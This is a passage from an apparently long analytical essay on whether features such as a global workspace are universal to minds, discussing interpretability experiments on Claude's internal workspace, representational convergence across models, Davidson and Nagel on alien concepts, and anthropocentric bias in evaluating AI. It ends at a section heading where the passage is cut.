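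Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when they asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. In a similar experiment, the model could break lines at the right width without any count of characters in its J-space, but the count appeared there when someone asked for it. Similarly, a person can ride a bicycle without thinking about balance, but can attend to it if asked.

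### What removing the workspace does

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly. They removed the ten most active patterns at each word, across a range of layers, except patterns for words the model was about to say. They then tested the model on fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest suppression left it about as good as before at judging whether a review was positive, answering multiple-choice questions and finding a phrase in a text. Its performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The damaged model did much worse than a smaller, intact Claude model at translating, summarising and writing sonnets.

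One result complicates the idea that minds need an internal workspace. The model's performance on school mathematics problems suffered much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps held the intermediate results instead of the internal workspace. The important feature may be a place to store those results where other processes can use them, and a mind with enough external storage might need a much smaller internal workspace.

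Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test based on the fact that people can react to something automatically but need control to hold back. The researchers described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked the model to name either the country or any other country. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace hardly affected how well the model named the country, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different one. So a feature that is unnecessary for saying a word can still be important for withholding it.

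The J-space also has some of the structure that the theory predicts:

- **Position.** It carries useful content only in the middle layers, starting about a third of the way through the network. Earlier layers deal with the input, and the last few with the next word.
- **Capacity.** When the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of them are present at any time, and only one or two in any single layer.
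- **Broadcast.** Later processing amplifies J-space patterns up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A few components specialise in passing them from one word to the next. Disabling these components reduced how often the model could report a concept that researchers had planted in it from 54 to 9 percent, while disabling the same number of random components did no such harm.
- **Sudden entry.** The researchers fed the model a blend of two country names. The early layers represented the blend in proportion, but from the start of the workspace the model settled on one country or the other.

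The small capacity of Claude's workspace is weak evidence that every mind needs a short-term store of about human size, which Dehaene and Naccache put at three or four items. The figure for Claude depends on what counts as present. Words from one category enter together, and about 25 patterns are usually active at once. Claude can also look back at any earlier word in the conversation exactly as it was, which people can't do, so its workspace serves a different function from human short-term memory.

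### Consciousness and convergence

None of this establishes that Claude is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues measured what information the model can report and reason with, which philosophers call access consciousness, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences. Claude also lacks some features the theory describes in the brain. Information passes through its layers in one direction, while loops of activity sustain the human workspace, and its network has no obvious separate processors competing to enter the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

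They nevertheless think that Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness, because they don't believe experience is anything beyond this sort of processing. They expect some critics to argue instead that the theory must be wrong, since Claude has a workspace and obviously feels nothing. The experiments can't settle this disagreement because both sides can accept every result, but functional importance doesn't depend on who is right.

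Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the workspace may be "a universal computational solution" to the problem of flexible thinking, which brains and machines reach separately. Gurnee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Nobody programmed a workspace into Claude, and it was there before Anthropic trained the model to behave as an assistant. A workspace also makes sense as engineering, because a result written once in a common format can serve many later processes.

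How strongly this supports universality depends on how plausible the other explanations are. Copying is a less obvious explanation here than for grammar, because human writing doesn't show how a brain broadcasts information. But people write down the thoughts that reach their workspace, and having something similar might be a good way to predict such writing. The design of the network could also be responsible. Engineers didn't build a workspace into Claude, but its layers all read from and write to a shared channel, which makes broadcasting easy because information that one layer puts there is available to every later layer.

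Suppose these influences would produce a workspace in 70 percent of language models even if other minds could do without one. Finding a workspace in a language model would then multiply the odds that all minds need one by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which would raise a probability of 0.2 to about 0.26. Nobody knows the true percentage, but it would have to be much lower than 70 for the finding to be strong evidence.

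The method also began with a human feature, the use of speech to find out what others are conscious of, so the researchers looked for what the model could put into words. They then found that the model also used the same patterns for reasoning, which the method didn't guarantee. But the Jacobian lens would have no words to work with in a mind that acted by moving its body and had no vocabulary, even if that mind had a functioning workspace.

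Most of the work comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, the model studied. According to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. This makes the findings less likely to be specific to Claude, but they may still depend on human writing, since both models were trained on it.

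### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim about convergence, the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) describes it as the idea that neural networks come to represent things more and more alike as they grow, even when they handle different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we see are imperfect copies of an ideal reality. Under the hypothesis, different models are all approaching the same statistical picture of the world.

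Two networks may store information in completely different formats, so comparing their numbers directly would be pointless. Researchers often compare neighbours instead. Suppose one model processes 1,000 photographs and another processes their captions. For the fox photograph and its caption, we list the ten other items that each model treats as most similar. If seven items are on both lists, the overlap is 0.7. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap across all 1,000 items. Random lists would score about 0.01.

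The measure captures small groups of similar things but very little of the overall arrangement. Two maps could show the same houses next to each other but put the neighbourhoods in different parts of town. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once.

Gröger and colleagues checked how much similarity such measures report when there is none. One can do this by shuffling the items, so that the fox in one model is paired with a train in the other, and recalculating the score. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that the size of the models and the practice of combining scores from many layers had inflated the results. After correction, CKA and other overall measures largely stopped showing greater agreement between larger models, but measures that compare neighbours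 still showed it. Larger models agreed more about which items are close together, but not about how close they are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, agree that neighbour overlap is too weak a test to establish the original claim, but they think it is still an open question whether models converge overall. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 10-layer models allow 100 comparisons and two 40-layer models allow 1,600, so larger models have more chances of a high score by luck. Shi and colleagues show that correcting the best-match score can itself make the trend disappear.

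Opinions differ widely on the evidence for convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "overwhelming" but concedes that nobody agrees on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, suggests that some of the apparent agreement may come from accidental correlations. Both can be partly right, because the models' agreement about neighbours has survived correction, but the larger claim about reality goes well beyond that agreement.

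### Data, design or the world

Even when models really do agree, it may be because they learn from similar data, because they have similar designs, or because there is only one good way to represent the world. Only the last of these would tell us much about minds in general.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) provides some evidence that shared design makes language models similar. It measures the similarity between models' representations before and after training, using CKA, on which identical representations score 1. Untrained models, whose settings were random, scored 0.864, while trained models scored only 0.612. The untrained models knew nothing about the world, so their similarity had to come from how people built them. The paper concludes that the similarity remaining after training comes from shared design and shared data.

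The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. Training might have destroyed the original similarity and created a new one for a different reason, for example because both models learned to represent the world accurately. CKA is also one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction. But the comparison shows that a high score alone is no evidence that two models have learned the same things about the world.

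The same paper finds that the agreement is concentrated in the stages where models process their input, before they decide on an answer, and that it is strongest on hard problems where their reasoning fails. If this is right, models may converge on how to describe a problem but not on how to solve it, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence about which kinds of thinking all minds share.

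Similarity in training data is hard to rule out, even when one model learns from photographs and another from text and they have no data in common. People took the photographs and wrote the text, and they photograph and write about the same things. Foxes and weddings, for example, appear in both far more often than the undersides of leaves.

Comparing models with brains doesn't avoid the problem. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if models and brains both approach an ideal picture of reality, larger models should match recordings of brain activity better than smaller ones, and so should models trained on more kinds of tasks or on images as well as text. These predictions are sensible, but they could also come true because human brains produced the text the models learned from.

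Varying the possible causes separately would be more informative. Researchers could create two simulated worlds with different regularities, put no human data in either, and train networks of several designs in each. If networks trained in the same world turn out similar despite their different designs, and networks of the same design turn out different when trained in different worlds, then the world explains the similarity. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) goes some way towards such experiments by examining whether learning to predict the results of actions makes models more alike.

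If the world is the cause, we could expect aliens that sense the same things as us, at about the same scale, to group some things as we do. Human knowledge would then be a fair guide to what they know. But we couldn't infer from this that they also use language or plan by setting subgoals.

### The experiment that would count most

AlphaZero learned without human games, but probes of its network don't show whether it uses the features they find. The experiments on Claude do show which internal patterns its behavior depends on, but Claude learned from human writing. A better experiment would be to train a capable system without any human output, then remove and restore a feature to see whether the system uses it.

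The system would need a rich environment, real or simulated, with no human text, pictures or demonstrations. It would have to become competent at a wide range of tasks, because finding a workspace in a chess program wouldn't show that general intelligence needs one. The designers should avoid building in the feature they hope to find. Every network has some design, so they would have to repeat the experiment with several very different designs.

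Researchers would then look for F by its function. For a workspace, they might look for information that many processes use and that the system needs only for unfamiliar problems, whether or not that information involves words. If the system is generally intelligent and clearly lacks F, F isn't universal, and there is nothing to remove.

If a system has F, researchers could disable F and compare the damage with that from disabling equally large parts at random. They could then restore F to check that the damage came from losing it and not from a side effect of the procedure. If performance returns when they put back the right contents but not scrambled ones, the system must be using the information in F. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar when they held the J-space at its original values while disturbing the rest of Claude's representation.

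To address the keystone problem, the researchers would next keep F disabled while the system went on learning, then train new systems with F blocked from the start. If the original system recovered, this would show that it had relied on F but that a mind can manage without it. If systems trained without F never become capable, but systems trained with F keep their abilities after losing it, then F is needed to acquire intelligence but not to exercise it. The aphasia studies couldn't separate these two roles.

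Testing the role of language would require groups of agents, since a system on its own has nobody to talk to. Researchers could train one group that can exchange signals and another that can't. If the first group invents something like a language, researchers could then block the signals to test whether each agent can still reason alone. The second group would show how far agents get when they can't tell one another what they have learned.

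A failure to recover would still be weaker evidence than a recovery. One system that regains its abilities without F proves that F is dispensable, at least for abilities of that level. A system that never regains them may have needed F, a better way of learning, or more training. The case for universality would require similar failures in many designs that had little in common.

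## How human standards shape the recognition and testing of other minds

Even if a system had learned nothing from people, people would still have to judge whether it was generally intelligent and whether some pattern of activity inside it was a memory or a plan. If we can make such judgements only by comparing the system with ourselves, human intelligence is a privileged reference point, at least for finding out about other minds.

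### Whether we could recognise a mind unlike ours

The strongest argument for this comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) argues against the doctrine that two groups could have concepts so different that neither could translate the other's thoughts.

In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from us. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, we will probably decide that he sees the boat correctly and means something different by the word.

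When we meet a stranger who speaks an unknown language, we don't know what her words mean or what she believes. We can observe only which sentences she accepts, and when. Suppose she accepts one sentence whenever it rains and rejects it when the rain stops. We would take the sentence to mean that it is raining, but only because we assume that she notices rain. Davidson calls this policy charity, and he argues that we can't begin to interpret her unless we assume that she is right about most things by our standards. Trying to interpret her could not show that her concepts were radically different from ours, because if we succeed, we will have found that she agrees with us about a great deal, and if we fail, we will have no evidence of what she believes.

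Davidson also held that nobody can lose the ability to speak a language and keep the power of thought. That is hard to accept, given that some people with aphasia could still do arithmetic and logic after losing their grammar. But a version of his argument applies even to creatures that don't speak. To conclude that ravens keep track of what their competitors know, researchers must assume that ravens want to keep their food and can see who is watching. Without such assumptions, researchers would have a record of a bird's movements but no reason to attribute thoughts to it.

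In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that limits on what we can think are not limits on what exists. Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability* that Nagel uses the example of people who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old. We understand truths that they never will, so beings whose mental abilities exceed ours to the same degree might understand truths that we never will.

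Edward thinks this shows only why Nagel's view is intuitive and doesn't answer philosophers' reasons for rejecting it. In his own example, a child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the other side could force checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow the explanation, even though it uses only concepts the child already has, such as "king" and "move". So even if we had all the concepts another mind used, we might still not understand what it did with them. Edward concludes that Nagel was wrong to count Davidson among the philosophers who think that reality can't go beyond human understanding.

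Davidson and Nagel can both be right, because Davidson's argument limits what we could have grounds to say about other minds, while Nagel's concerns what minds there might be. If we can recognise only minds that share most of our beliefs about their surroundings, every mind we survey will share them, whether or not unrecognised minds do. A survey therefore can't show that all minds share those beliefs. The world-model theorem doesn't avoid this problem, because the observer has to know which goals the agent is pursuing before learning anything from its choices.

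However, charity requires less similarity than it may seem. To interpret a creature, we have to assume that it notices rain or wants food, but not that it talks to itself, plans by setting subgoals, or can keep only a few items in mind. Most features that people propose as universal are therefore ones that a recognisable mind could lack.

### Comparing machines with an imaginary human

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) describes a bias, which Buckner calls anthropofabulation, in how researchers judge what deep neural networks can do. It combines a human-centred definition of an ability with an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform, so the machine has to meet a standard that people don't meet either.

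Buckner takes the idea from research on animals. Some experimenters compared children sitting on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers from behind Plexiglas. This comparison seems fair to anyone who thinks human intelligence is independent of its surroundings, because on that view sitting on the lap shouldn't affect how well the children do.

One of his cases concerns the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people do. Engineers commonly train image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures, while an infant seems to learn about a new toy from a single encounter. Buckner argues that this comparison undercounts the infant's experience. Human vision has a rough frame rate of 10 to 12 images a second, the rate people need to see motion as continuous. Ten minutes with a toy would then provide between 6,000 and 7,200 images, many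 from different angles. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, sometimes in new combinations. Recordings from rats showed them mentally exploring routes through a maze they had never taken. If the infant's brain replayed each image only a few times, the total would reach Buckner's estimate of tens of thousands of training examples.

This is a fair correction, but it doesn't remove the difference. Successive views of one toy are nearly identical, so 7,000 of them teach much less about toys in general than photographs of 7,000 different toys. The gap is also large in Go. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while Buckner estimates that its human opponent, Lee Sedol, could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Even if Lee had replayed every game in his head 100 times, AlphaGo would have had 20 times as much practice.

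Buckner has a better reply to claims about learning from one example. People can often copy an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once, but they have spent years reading and writing other characters. A fair comparison would have to count that practice or let the machine practice too.

Anthropofabulation can therefore lead us to think human intelligence depends on a feature that humans don't really have. If nobody learns from a single example without long preparation, the human case gives us no reason to think that other minds must. The same applies to the idea that an intelligent being has direct knowledge of its own reasons. In experiments on choice blindness, people choose between options, and the experimenter then secretly hands them one they didn't choose. Most readily explain why they chose it, often without noticing the switch. Humans evidently get by with much less self-knowledge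 than they think they have.

### Two ways to underrate a machine

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes two further errors. Both depend on the distinction between competence, which is what a system can do under fair conditions, and performance, which is how well it does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the subject may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models usually remember only the second possibility.

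The first error, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to overlook obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability being tested. One of their examples is a dispute about grammar. In the sentence "The dogs that the girl near the trees likes are asleep", the verb "are" has to agree with "dogs", although "girl" and "trees" come between them. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models. But the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen (2024) gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

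Deciding what counts as an obstacle is often harder. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a post based on her 2025 lecture. She and Martha Lewis tested people and GPT models on analogies in made-up alphabets. Suppose the alphabet begins x, q, b, m, t. If x q b changes to x q m, what should q b m change to? The last letter moves one place along, so the answer is q b t. People did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, while the models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to make analogies. Webb and colleagues, who had earlier reported that models were good at analogies, replied that the new problems required counting positions in a list, which the models couldn't do reliably without a tool such as a program interpreter.

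If researchers could excuse every failure this way, no result would count against a machine. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require that an obstacle lower performance and that it be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Researchers can easily check the first condition by letting the model count with a tool and seeing whether its analogies improve. To check the second, they must judge what an analogy is. Keeping track of positions seems like a separate skill when there are 26 letters, but a system that couldn't tell which letter came next in a list of five would hardly understand the problem.

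Mechanistic chauvinism is the error of treating any difference from the human way of doing something as evidence that a machine can't really do it. Some neuroanatomists once made a similar mistake about birds, denying that they could have advanced cognition because they have no layered cortex.

An experiment on arithmetic shows why the inference is bad. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned to represent numbers as rotations around a circle and to add by combining the rotations. Few people would add that way, but it works for sums that weren't in the training data. Millière and Rathkopf cite the experiment to make a different point. While the network was still learning, answers it had memorised interfered with its general method, so it got new sums wrong even though it already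 had a way to work them out. Someone could therefore make both errors about the same network, dismissing it early in training because it failed and later because its successful method was strange.

The mechanism still matters as evidence. In a 2024 draft of the paper, Millière and Rathkopf say that a system with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not answer a sum that wasn't in the table. A person who can add on a 12-hour clock can also add on a 24-hour one, and we would want to know whether the network could. If it can't, its ability is narrower than ours because its method covers fewer cases, not because the method differs from the human one.

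### Starting with humans and revising

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition seems to be the proper yardstick for language models, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language and the models learned from what humans wrote.

Millière and Rathkopf answer that it depends on how researchers use the human standard. They argue that research has to begin by comparing models with people, but that human abilities should serve only as a template for the search. The philosopher Ali Boyle calls categories used this way "investigative kinds". For example, researchers look for something like human memory, study the mechanism they find, and change their idea of memory if the mechanism doesn't fit. The revised idea may lead them to a different mechanism and further changes. Millière and Rathkopf think this process could eventually produce a new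 set of categories designed for machines.

The objection's point about training has more merit than this suggests. A language model that learned to predict human writing has probably picked up many human distinctions, so human categories are a sensible first guess for describing it. But that is no reason to apply them to an octopus, or to a machine that learned only by exploring.

It is also unclear how far revising our standards can remove their human bias. In *Anthropocentrism*, an essay on consciousness in animals and machines, Ye (2025) compares the human point of view to a pair of spectacles that nobody can take off, but argues that we can still correct for some of the distortion. For example, researchers often test whether animals recognise themselves by marking them and putting them in front of a mirror, a method designed for sighted primates. Dogs do badly on this test, but they rely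 more on smell than on sight. Horowitz (2017) therefore gave them an "olfactory mirror" and found that they could distinguish their own altered scent from the scents of others.

The history of temperature is a more encouraging example, because it shows that a concept that begins with human sensation can later be used to correct it. People first judged heat by touch, which is unreliable. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature because metal draws heat out of the hand faster. The first people to make thermometers had to rely on touch, since nothing else connected a rising column of liquid with heat. But once different thermometers gave matching readings and allowed better predictions, people trusted them over their own hands and went on to measure temperatures that no hand could survive.

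Ideas about minds could improve in the same way if something other than resemblance to humans can correct them. Prediction and ablation might both do this. If we call part of a language model its short-term memory, we will expect the model to forget things that it can in fact look up word for word, and that failed prediction is a reason to change the category. In ablation, when researchers disable what they take to be a single mechanism and two unrelated abilities disappear, they learn something about the system whether or not humans have anything comparable.

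Davidson considers a chain of small steps like this. Imagine that we can translate Saturnian into English, and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but that nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Plutonian concepts would then be completely alien to us, yet connected to ours by manageable steps. Davidson replies that we would have no way to tell that the Saturnian was really translating. This is a good reply when the steps depend on somebody else's word. In research, though, the people who take each step already understand the one before it, and can check the new categories against evidence. Physicists today use concepts that an astronomer in ancient Babylon could not have translated, but each generation learned them from the one before. (Davidson could fairly say that concepts people can learn this way were never radically alien.)

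Revising human standards is more likely to change our answers about other minds than the questions we ask about them. The smell test suits dogs better than the mirror test, but it still measures self-recognition, which researchers study because it interests people. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes Juliane Bräuer and Natalie Uomini's review of 40 years of research. They want psychologists to stop using human intelligence as the benchmark and study each species in its own right. They recommend paying more attention to abilities in which animals outperform humans, such as navigation, pattern recognition and waiting for a reward. This would be an improvement, but people have all of these abilities too. Researchers might never think to look for an ability with no human counterpart, much as a search of AlphaZero for human chess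 concepts could not find any others.

### Reading human abilities into other systems

The opposite error is anthropomorphism, attributing human qualities to something without good evidence. Mitchell illustrates it with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all apparently smiling. The baby is probably happy, but the monkey's expression is a sign of terror, and the robot is carrying out a programmed response to a human face.

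The classic case is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic and read clocks, tapping out the answers with his hoof. He could do it even when his trainer was away, and in 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the tests and found that Hans could not answer when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse was watching for tiny changes of expression and stopped tapping when he saw them, even when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

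The horse Clever Hans couldn't do arithmetic, but he was remarkably good at reading faces. The first investigators were looking for a human ability, so they credited him with arithmetic and missed the skill he had. The first error was anthropomorphism and the second was anthropocentric bias. The same control experiment corrected both, so avoiding one doesn't require leaning towards the other.

Researchers can over-interpret human infants too. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet struggle to climb a hill. One character then helped it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the infants reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce only after being pushed down, the infants preferred the pusher, and when it bounced in both scenes, they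 chose each character about equally often. The first study's lead author objected that the second team's climber didn't seem to be trying to get anywhere. A much larger 2024 study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

Mitchell proposes that people who study AI watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in AI systems, and design control experiments that could prove them wrong. She also asks them to vary the test materials, investigate how a system gets its answers, separate competence from performance, analyse errors, and publish negative results.

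Her group applied some of these ideas to ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about basic concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for three leading AI models. In the remaining cases, which a test of accuracy alone would count as successes, the models' rules either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without using the intended concept.

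Whether an unintended rule is a mistake is harder to judge. Several rules can fit the same examples, just as more than one formula fits the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The models also received the grids as arrays of numbers, with 2 for red and 8 for light blue, while people saw the colours. A model that looks for patterns in the numbers is therefore using information it was given and people were not. The designers regard the numbers as arbitrary, but nothing in the grids shows this.

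Mitchell's best reason for preferring the intended rules is that people need to know how these systems will behave in human surroundings. That is a good reason, and researchers can check whether a model relies on unintended rules by changing the colour codes and seeing whether it still succeeds. But this reasoning makes the human standard part of the test, since Mitchell defines a robust system as one that copes with variations that wouldn't affect a human's answers. An extraterrestrial examiner might choose variations that wouldn't affect its own species' answers, and find that humans were not robust.

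### Definitions built on human abilities

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence explicitly use humans as the standard. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification psychologists developed from the results of many different mental tests. The ten broad areas, which include reasoning, mathematics, working memory, the storage of long-term memories, hearing and speed, each contribute a tenth of the total score.

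The definition lets researchers identify which human abilities a machine has and which it lacks, and track its progress. If a machine has vast knowledge but can't form lasting memories, more knowledge won't make up for the gap, because knowledge counts for only a tenth of the total score. Like Chollet's human-centred scope, the definition is a reasonable choice for anyone who wants to know how a machine compares with people.

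The ten-area score was not designed to cover all possible minds, and its equal weighting is one of several things that stop it from doing so. Even in humans, the ten areas don't contribute equally to what a mind can do. A mind that couldn't store anything new would lose the same tenth of the score as one that couldn't hear. Yet deaf people are as generally intelligent as anyone else, while people who cannot form new memories need constant help.

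Another problem is that psychologists identify the abilities, as they do the general factor g, from differences among people, so the method can't detect anything on which people don't differ. If every adult were equally good at understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight, that ability would not appear as a separate factor, even if all the other abilities depended on it.

Abilities that go together in humans need not go together in other minds. Dornhaus noted that one of an animal's skills poorly predicts its others, and Bräuer and Uomini found the same unevenness in chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows. When a person passes a medical exam, we can assume they have many abilities it didn't test, such as following a conversation, because people who know that much medicine nearly always have them. Mitchell points out that such assumptions may not hold for machines. Anyone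 who uses a human test on another kind of mind therefore has to find out what success on it predicts for that kind of mind.

A low score is therefore hard to interpret when the mind is very unlike ours. An extraterrestrial that communicated by smell and took a week to form each thought would do badly in several of the ten areas, but could still be more generally intelligent than us. A high score would be more informative, because a machine with full marks would show that a mind can have all these abilities without a human brain or childhood. Researchers would still have to use ablation to learn whether the machine needed any of those abilities.

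## Judging importance by the most capable mind known

If a machine outscored every adult in all ten areas of the AGI definition, researchers might reasonably use it instead of humans as their reference point. Under the relative view, a cognitive feature is important only relative to the most capable intelligence known so far, so when we find a more capable mind, we examine it and revise our judgments of which features matter.

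At its best, this rule is modest and useful. It involves no claims about unknown minds, and it doesn't require anyone to think of every possible way to solve a problem, which Allen Newell failed to do for chess. Anyone who uses it also commits in advance to what would change the verdict, which people who declare that every mind needs language rarely do.

### What being in the lead proves

The most capable mind known can have features that contribute nothing to its lead. In the mid-nineteenth century, the fastest merchant ships were clippers, which had sails and usually a carved figure on the bow. Someone who judged importance only by what the fastest ships had would have counted both as important, although only the sails drove the ship. The relative view therefore also needs an ablation test, in which a feature counts only if the leading mind does worse without it.

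Even then, the rule is ambiguous, because a feature can contribute to human performance without contributing to humans' advantage over other animals. People rely heavily on long-term memory, but if chimpanzees remember about as well, memory doesn't explain why people can do more than chimpanzees. For the question about all minds, contribution to performance matters more, because a feature that every capable animal relies on is a better candidate for universal importance than one that only separates the most capable animal from the next.

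On the relative view, discovering a more capable mind can also change whether a feature counts as important without changing what the feature does. If we heard from an extraterrestrial mind that was more capable than ours and never formed subgoals, subgoals would stop counting as important, even though they would help people solve a Rubik's cube as much as before.

A defender of the relative view could reply that the verdict was only about the available evidence. When surveyors find a higher mountain, the highest known mountain changes, but the old one's height does not. This reply is fair, but it makes the relative view a rule about what we may claim rather than an account of what makes a feature important. The relative view would then be compatible with the universal view, because someone could believe that certain features matter to every mind and use the most capable known mind as a provisional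 guide to which ones they are.

The most capable mind known is a better guide to which features minds can do without than to which they need. Crows reason without a layered cortex, which shows that reasoning up to their level doesn't require one. If a mind without a layered cortex could do everything people can do, it would show that no human ability requires one. But if the most capable mind needs a feature, we learn only that one design needs it, and that mind's greater ability is no further evidence that other minds need it too.

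### Whether there is a most capable mind

The relative view also assumes that one known mind is the most capable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that nobody can put all minds on a single scale without making arbitrary choices. They imagine someone who lists every type of task, decides how much each should count, measures how well a mind does at them, and combines the results into an overall score. Someone else could start with an equally plausible list and get a very different score. The same problem arose in weighting environments, but here it affects the ranking of whole minds.

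Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think "human-level" is a poor fixed point on any such scale, partly because people move it. For example, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, would probably have called today's models artificial general intelligence if he had seen them seven years ago, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He now says they still cannot learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

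But even without a single scale, some comparisons between minds aren't arbitrary. Suppose there are only two types of task. A person scores 80 on the first and 40 on the second, a machine scores 50 and 90, and a chimpanzee scores 20 and 10. The chimpanzee comes last however much each type counts. The person beats the machine only if the first type counts for more than 62.5 percent of the total. So we can say that the person and the machine are both more capable than the chimpanzee, but not which of them is the most capable. (Real comparisons are messier, because most animals beat people at something. To put people above dogs, we have to exclude weightings that count little besides smell.)

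If no mind is better than all the others at nearly everything, the relative view has several minds as reference points. A feature may matter to one of them and not to another, in which case the relative view is much the same as the pluralist view.

Test scores suggest that a single scale might work better for language models than for minds in general. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published results for 39 models on 14 tests. A single combined score accounted for 90 percent of the variation among the 19 models that had results on five main tests, which covered mathematics, programming, and general and scientific knowledge. The equivalent figure for people is usually 40 to 60 percent.

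This is weaker evidence for a general ability than it sounds, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Among children aged four to fourteen, height, vocabulary and running speed also rise together, though no single ability lies behind all three. Krakauer points out this problem himself, and adds that the models learned from overlapping collections of text. The pattern also seems to be weakening. On a set of four tests, one score accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to build models that reason at length before they answer. The later group contains just four models, so the drop may be due to chance. Even if we could perfectly rank language models on tests that people wrote for them, we couldn't use that ranking to place an octopus.

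### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, in what it does or how it does it, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. The terms are openly human-centred, but they don't imply that familiar minds are better. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met so far. They expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

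Image classifiers make mistakes of this kind. Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier that had labelled it correctly then mislabels it. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that these changes affect features of the image that classifiers use consistently and people can't see. Their finding counts against the conclusion some critics drew, that such systems had never learned what the labels meant. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody infers from them that people lack general intelligence.

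Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against drawing general conclusions from a single bizarre failure or brilliant success. That is good advice, but the idea of strange intelligence could be used to excuse too much. Even unfamiliar kinds of failure narrow the range of environments a mind can cope with.

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell gives an example from school arithmetic. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Mitchell reports that Apple researchers found in 2025 that all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. Those models are now old, but a system confused by such details is worse at arithmetic than one that ignores them, however familiar or strange the two may be.

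Mitchell stresses that an AI system's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at others. This makes it hard to identify the most capable mind from a few tests.

### The threshold that humans crossed

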